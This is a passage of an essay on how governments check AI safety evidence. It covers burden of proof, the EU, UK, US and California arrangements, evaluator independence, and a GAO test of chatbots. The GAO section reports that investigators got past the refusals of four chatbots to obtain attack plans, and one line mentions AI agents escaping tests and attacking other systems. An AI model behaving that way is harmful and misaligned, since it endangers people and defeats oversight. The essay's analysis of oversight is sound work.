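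None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, and DeepMind had raised several of the objections itself. The reviewers thought the gaps reflected the state of the field. Their review came nearly a year after the safety case, which DeepMind had meant to cover only the model's immediate successors within four months.

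The team's members had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, and the reviewers expect most successful teams to need a similar mix. All six had strong scientific or technical backgrounds, though some had never worked on a safety case. Their pooled doubts from the first reading already included many of the problems that the later analysis developed, but the members who knew more about AI and safety engineering had spotted more of them.

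### How much evidence should come first

The reviewers wanted a developer to provide more evidence before it deployed a model, while other people want governments to provide more before they regulate developers. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a narrower position, calling for a high standard of evidence for policies that require a major commitment from a government.

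Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence will make governments neglect some risks, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation.

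Casper and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process rules limit how developers work, for instance by making them register a large model, report incidents or pay for an independent assessment. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules.

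The history of tobacco shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it does not show that this call is one. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it. Casper and colleagues also use only historical examples in which the early warnings were right. The swine flu programme would have been a useful counterexample.

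The two groups are closer than this suggests, since Bommasani's group asked for a high standard only where a policy is hard to reverse. In 2025 the same researchers and three others recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal threats. All three would fit easily on Casper's list. The two groups may still disagree about which rules are light enough to adopt on weak evidence. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registration negligible, but an independent assessment can take a lot of work. The DeepMind review took four months of one person's time in total and covered one argument about one model.

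A process rule also does little good if officials ignore what they learn from it. Suppose an accident would cost £10 billion, and the minister can either delay a model for three months of extra testing or require its developer to submit reports.

| Rule | Cost | Chance of preventing an accident that would otherwise happen | Worth its cost if the chance of an accident exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | £50 million | 100% | 0.5% |
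| Reports that officials often act on | £1 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reports that officials seldom act on | £1 million | 1% | 1% |

The figures are invented, and any delay might fail. But they show that the cheap rule needs less evidence of danger than the expensive one only if someone with the power to respond reads the reports.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may commit itself to rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The researchers recommend no particular policy, but they report that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some safety practices by law, so officials there no longer have to choose between full regulation and none.

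### Who has to prove it

As in the courts, weak evidence usually defeats the side that has to prove its case. Suppose a law restricts any model with a time horizon above 30 hours. METR's standard method gives a range of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the outcome would depend on which side the legislators had given the burden of proof. The model would go unrestricted if the regulator had to prove that it was over the limit, but would be restricted if OpenAI had to prove that it was under.

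The DeepMind safety case could also pass or fail on the same evidence. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, which they consider a good defence against a developer's bias in its own favour. They treated doubts that DeepMind had not resolved as reasons to reject the case. An official who wanted evidence of actual harm before restricting a model would have found none in the review and let DeepMind continue, even if she agreed with the reviewers about every test result.

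When nobody can prove whether a model is safe, somebody still has to bear the consequences, so no rule about the burden of proof is neutral. The burden should depend mainly on which mistake would do more harm. If the minister wrongly keeps a model out of government offices for three months, the offices lose some convenience and perhaps some money, whereas thousands of people may go unpaid if she wrongly lets it into the payroll system. She therefore has a reason to make the developer prove that a model is safe for payroll, but much less reason to do so for a tool that drafts press releases.

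An official can put the burden of proof on one side and still apply the same standard of proof to everyone, if she chooses the burden before she sees the results, explains it by how bad each mistake would be, and applies it to every developer. It would be unfair to demand proof of safety from a company she distrusts but proof of danger from the critics of a company she likes.

She could also announce what she will do with each possible result. If a model's time horizon is below an agreed limit on every reasonable way of counting, offices may use it for approved work. If it is above the limit on all of them, they may not use it. If the result depends on how the evaluators treat cheating, offices may use the model only on systems that hold no personal records until someone runs a better test. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall into this last group, which would give OpenAI a reason to help METR design the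 better test.

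## Who checks AI safety evidence for governments

The technology minister would limit what GPT-5.6 Sol may be used for until someone runs a better test. She cannot run the test herself, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, so a third party has to run it.

The testers will need access to the model without its safeguards and to the developer's own data. They will also need staff who can tell whether a test was hard enough. The testers should not depend on the developer or on politicians, who may want a particular answer. Someone must also have the power to act on a bad result. The main arrangements in force or adopted by December 2026 compare as follows.

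| | Access to models and data | Technical staff | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers | More than 100 | Part of a ministry | None of its own |
| US centre (CAISSI) | By agreement with developers | A tiny team | Staff reportedly answer to a White House office | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models | Its own staff and a panel of outside experts | Part of the European Commission | Fines, restrictions and recalls |
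| California | Receives reports but cannot demand a test | No testing body of its own | Developers may choose and pay their verifiers | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | Each company decides | The company's and its auditor's | Each company chooses its auditor | Left to the company's board |

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry and tests leading models before their release. No British law requires developers to give it access, and it cannot stop a release. Developers may cooperate because they get expert testing and because refusing might suggest they have something to hide. But people are often not suspicious enough when information is withheld, and a minister may not even hear that a developer has refused.

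The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a division of the Commerce Department. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent head. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that White House officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order.

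In November two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions, but their account fits an earlier one. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

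One argument for the change is that it would bring the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need for this. Warnings about the West Coast rail competition never reached the British minister in a usable form, and a shorter route from the specialists to her might have helped. Supporters also hope the centre will get more attention and money.

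Staff may soften findings that their new superiors dislike. President Trump wants the United States to dominate AI, and a report that a leading American model is unsafe would be unwelcome. The ban on publishing makes this worse, because outsiders cannot compare the centre's assessments with what officials say. A description of how a model breaks into computers may help criminals, so it is reasonable to keep the method secret, but that does not justify withholding the conclusion.

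Keeping such a centre independent of developers is also hard, because many of the people who know enough to run it have worked for a developer. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign only days after he started leading the centre. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

### A developer's claim in Brussels

The European Union has given its AI Office stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026. Suppose a developer claims that its powerful new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The claim could reach the commissioners, most of whom are generalists, in these steps:

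1. The developer tests the model, assesses the risks and keeps a record of both, as the Act requires for the most capable models.
2. The AI Office can demand the record. Its staff might notice, for example, that the testers gave the model only an hour for each attempt.
3. If the documents do not settle the matter, the Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and the developer must give them access.
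4. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of developers, can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects a specific danger.
5. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Specialists outside the company can therefore examine the claim at the second, third and fourth steps, before a commissioner has to make a decision. But the Office does not have to test every model, and for many claims it may read only the developer's account. The Commission, which is also trying to attract AI companies to Europe, chooses the panel's members and runs the Office. The powers are four months old, so nobody yet knows how willingly the Commission will use them.

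### The same claim in California

Many of the largest AI companies are based in California, where the main AI safety law is Senate Bill 53 of 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess the risk of catastrophic events, such as those causing 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

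The developer in the example would publish its framework and a report on the new model. It would also send the state's Office of Emergency Services its assessments of the risks of using the model internally. State officials could read these documents, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if the company makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but would first need some evidence that the statement was false.

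Such evidence might come from an employee, since the law protects whistleblowers. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, but only those involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so an attempted break-in that hurt nobody might not count. If no employee speaks up, the law may provide no outside check until an accident happens. The California Legislature also exempted the incident reports from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't use them to check the company's claims.

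### The argument from earlier industries

Governor Newsom commissioned the study behind this law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know about their systems and others check it. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* says the report drew on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy.

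The internet's early designers gave little thought to security, and engineers have spent decades working around their choices. That is a reason to act before an industry's practices become hard to change. Tobacco companies knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public, and oil companies' scientists predicted global warming while the companies cast doubt on it. If governments had been able to demand the internal research in both industries, they would have learned of the harm sooner.

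Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe Senate Bill 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The bill leaves risk management largely to developers because they have much of the expertise.

The history supports disclosure better than it supports trust. The tobacco and oil companies had the expertise too, and outsiders learned much of what they knew from lawsuits and leaked documents. The comparison also breaks down at one point. A tobacco company could hide a finding because it had one, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do. Making it publish everything it knows will not reveal an ability that nobody has tested for, so the state needs some way to get tests done. (The cases are also ones in which the danger was real, as with the examples that Casper and colleagues chose.)

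### Verifiers that nobody has to hire

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that might supply those tests. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 813 allows a state agency to designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for these organizations by May 2027 and to complete the first work on the registry by December (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

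The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire a verifier. A developer that hires one can pay market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The verifier must report to the state every year on its methods, funding and governance. The law does not require the report to include what the verifier found in any model, so officials could read it without learning anything about the models themselves.

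CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early version of the bill would have rewarded developers who volunteered for certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Removing it gave up a strong incentive for developers to seek an audit, but that incentive would also have encouraged them to choose a lenient auditor.

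Illinois has a law similar to Senate Bill 53 and will go further by making audits a duty from 2028.

California may follow. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that a state agency had developed with four outside experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main ones. The state would set safety standards, license the verifiers and make developers submit to independent tests. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that verifiers would give regulators their full findings and that a developer could challenge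 a shutdown in court.

Together these measures would close most of the gaps in California's system, but they won't take effect unless the legislature passes them. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 also included outside audits and a shutdown requirement. He asked for the new recommendations after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems.

The shutdown power would put a generalist under more pressure than any other proposal here. An official might have a few hours to decide whether the evidence of an imminent catastrophe was strong enough to justify switching off a product that millions of people use. She would have little chance of deciding well unless a verifier already knew the model and could report its findings to her at once.

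### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and conduct, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

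The audit evidence goes to a company director, who is a generalist, and none of the commitments requires the company to tell the government what the auditor found. The accord also sets no standard for passing an audit, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

An AI company's board can stop a release the same day, without a new law or a court hearing, and its members can see confidential material that the company might fight to keep from a regulator. But directors also have to consider the company's profits, and most people a cyberattack would harm are not shareholders. If the board decides to accept a risk, those people's representatives may not know.

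### Who pays the evaluator

California's law and the accord both leave testing largely to private evaluators, who often have contracts with the companies they examine. This arrangement is attractive because governments lack the staff to test every model, developers have plenty of money, and it seems fair that the company creating a risk should pay to have it examined.

Critics object that evaluators who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says she has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, compares evaluators to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for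 the rating they wanted.

If a developer can shop around for evaluators, a published pass is weaker evidence of safety, even if every evaluator is honest. When a safe model passed a test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent, a single pass moved the minister from even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of safety. If the developer can go to three evaluators whose errors are unrelated, and publish only a pass, an unsafe model will get at least one pass about 66 per cent of the time, and a safe one almost always. The published pass should then move the minister from even odds to only about 3 to 2, although the certificate looks the same.

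The state could prevent this by assigning the evaluator, an option listed for consideration in California's November recommendations. It could also make developers register every evaluation before it starts. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

A common fund would end auditors' dependence on developers for fees, but they would still depend on them for access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them. That pressure will last as long as developers can refuse access. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff and leave them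 full control of what they write. If a company then punished one group for its criticism, the others could still evaluate the company.

Companies could not refuse compulsory audits, but they may behave differently during them. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment only serves to meet a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both concerns are plausible, but a legal duty seems the smaller risk, because a company can cancel a voluntary audit as soon as the results become awkward.

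People also move between these organisations. Singer and colleagues disclose that, since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's emergency services office. The moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, and the state office gains someone who understands the subject. But officials can't rule out that someone who checks developers hopes to work for one.

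### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In his order, Newsom asked whether the largest developers should have to let verifiers into their laboratories for regular audits. An evaluator on site could examine a model while the company was still training it or using it internally. She could read months of records of its behavior, instead of testing a finished product for a few weeks before launch. She might also be able to tell whether a fall in incidents was a real improvement, which METR could not do from outside.

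Time on site would also give evaluators the fluency that Collins gained among physicists. They would learn which engineers had doubts about a test and which shortcuts everyone took. But they would also make friends at the laboratory, and might come to share the staff's view of what was normal. The American nuclear regulator has a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, so it limits how long each may stay. The regulator also employs the inspectors, so the plant cannot send them away.

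An evaluator the developer has invited is in a weaker position. The heads of leading AI companies have promised to let outside auditors evaluate their models, but AP points out that the companies can limit the auditors' access or drop them. An on-site evaluator will also have to sign confidentiality agreements, which may stop her from telling an official about a danger she knows of. Embedding an evaluator is therefore most useful where the law protects her position and lets her report directly to the regulator. CalMatters' account of what California's advisers recommended in November does not mention on-site evaluators.

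### What Congress hears from companies

Members of Congress have to write laws about AI systems without an institute of their own to test them. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which explained technical subjects to members. Many members now rely on briefings from the industry.

A developer is often the only organisation that can describe an unreleased model, and it can send an expert to a senator's office within days. The senator can question the expert, but she sees only what the company has chosen to show her. Competition between companies will not always reveal the rest. A rival has a reason to expose one developer's weak safeguards, but no developer has much reason to volunteer evidence for a rule that would cost them all money.

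Congress can also order its own tests. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes how Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate. In the spring of 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They picked two of the platforms at random to ask about a bomb attack and asked the other two about an attack on the electricity grid. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round these safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They judged the resulting plans largely viable.

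The GAO published its conclusions but withheld the prompts and methods, as CAISSI could also do. It agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare the platforms. The investigators also drew on other sources and their own experience, so the tests do not show how much the AI systems added to what a determined person could have found elsewhere.

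Even so, four successful bypasses are enough to refute a claim that the safeguards could not be bypassed, and a senator can see this without statistics. When another company tells her that its model refuses dangerous requests, she can ask how long its own testers took to get past the refusals and whether the GAO may test them too.
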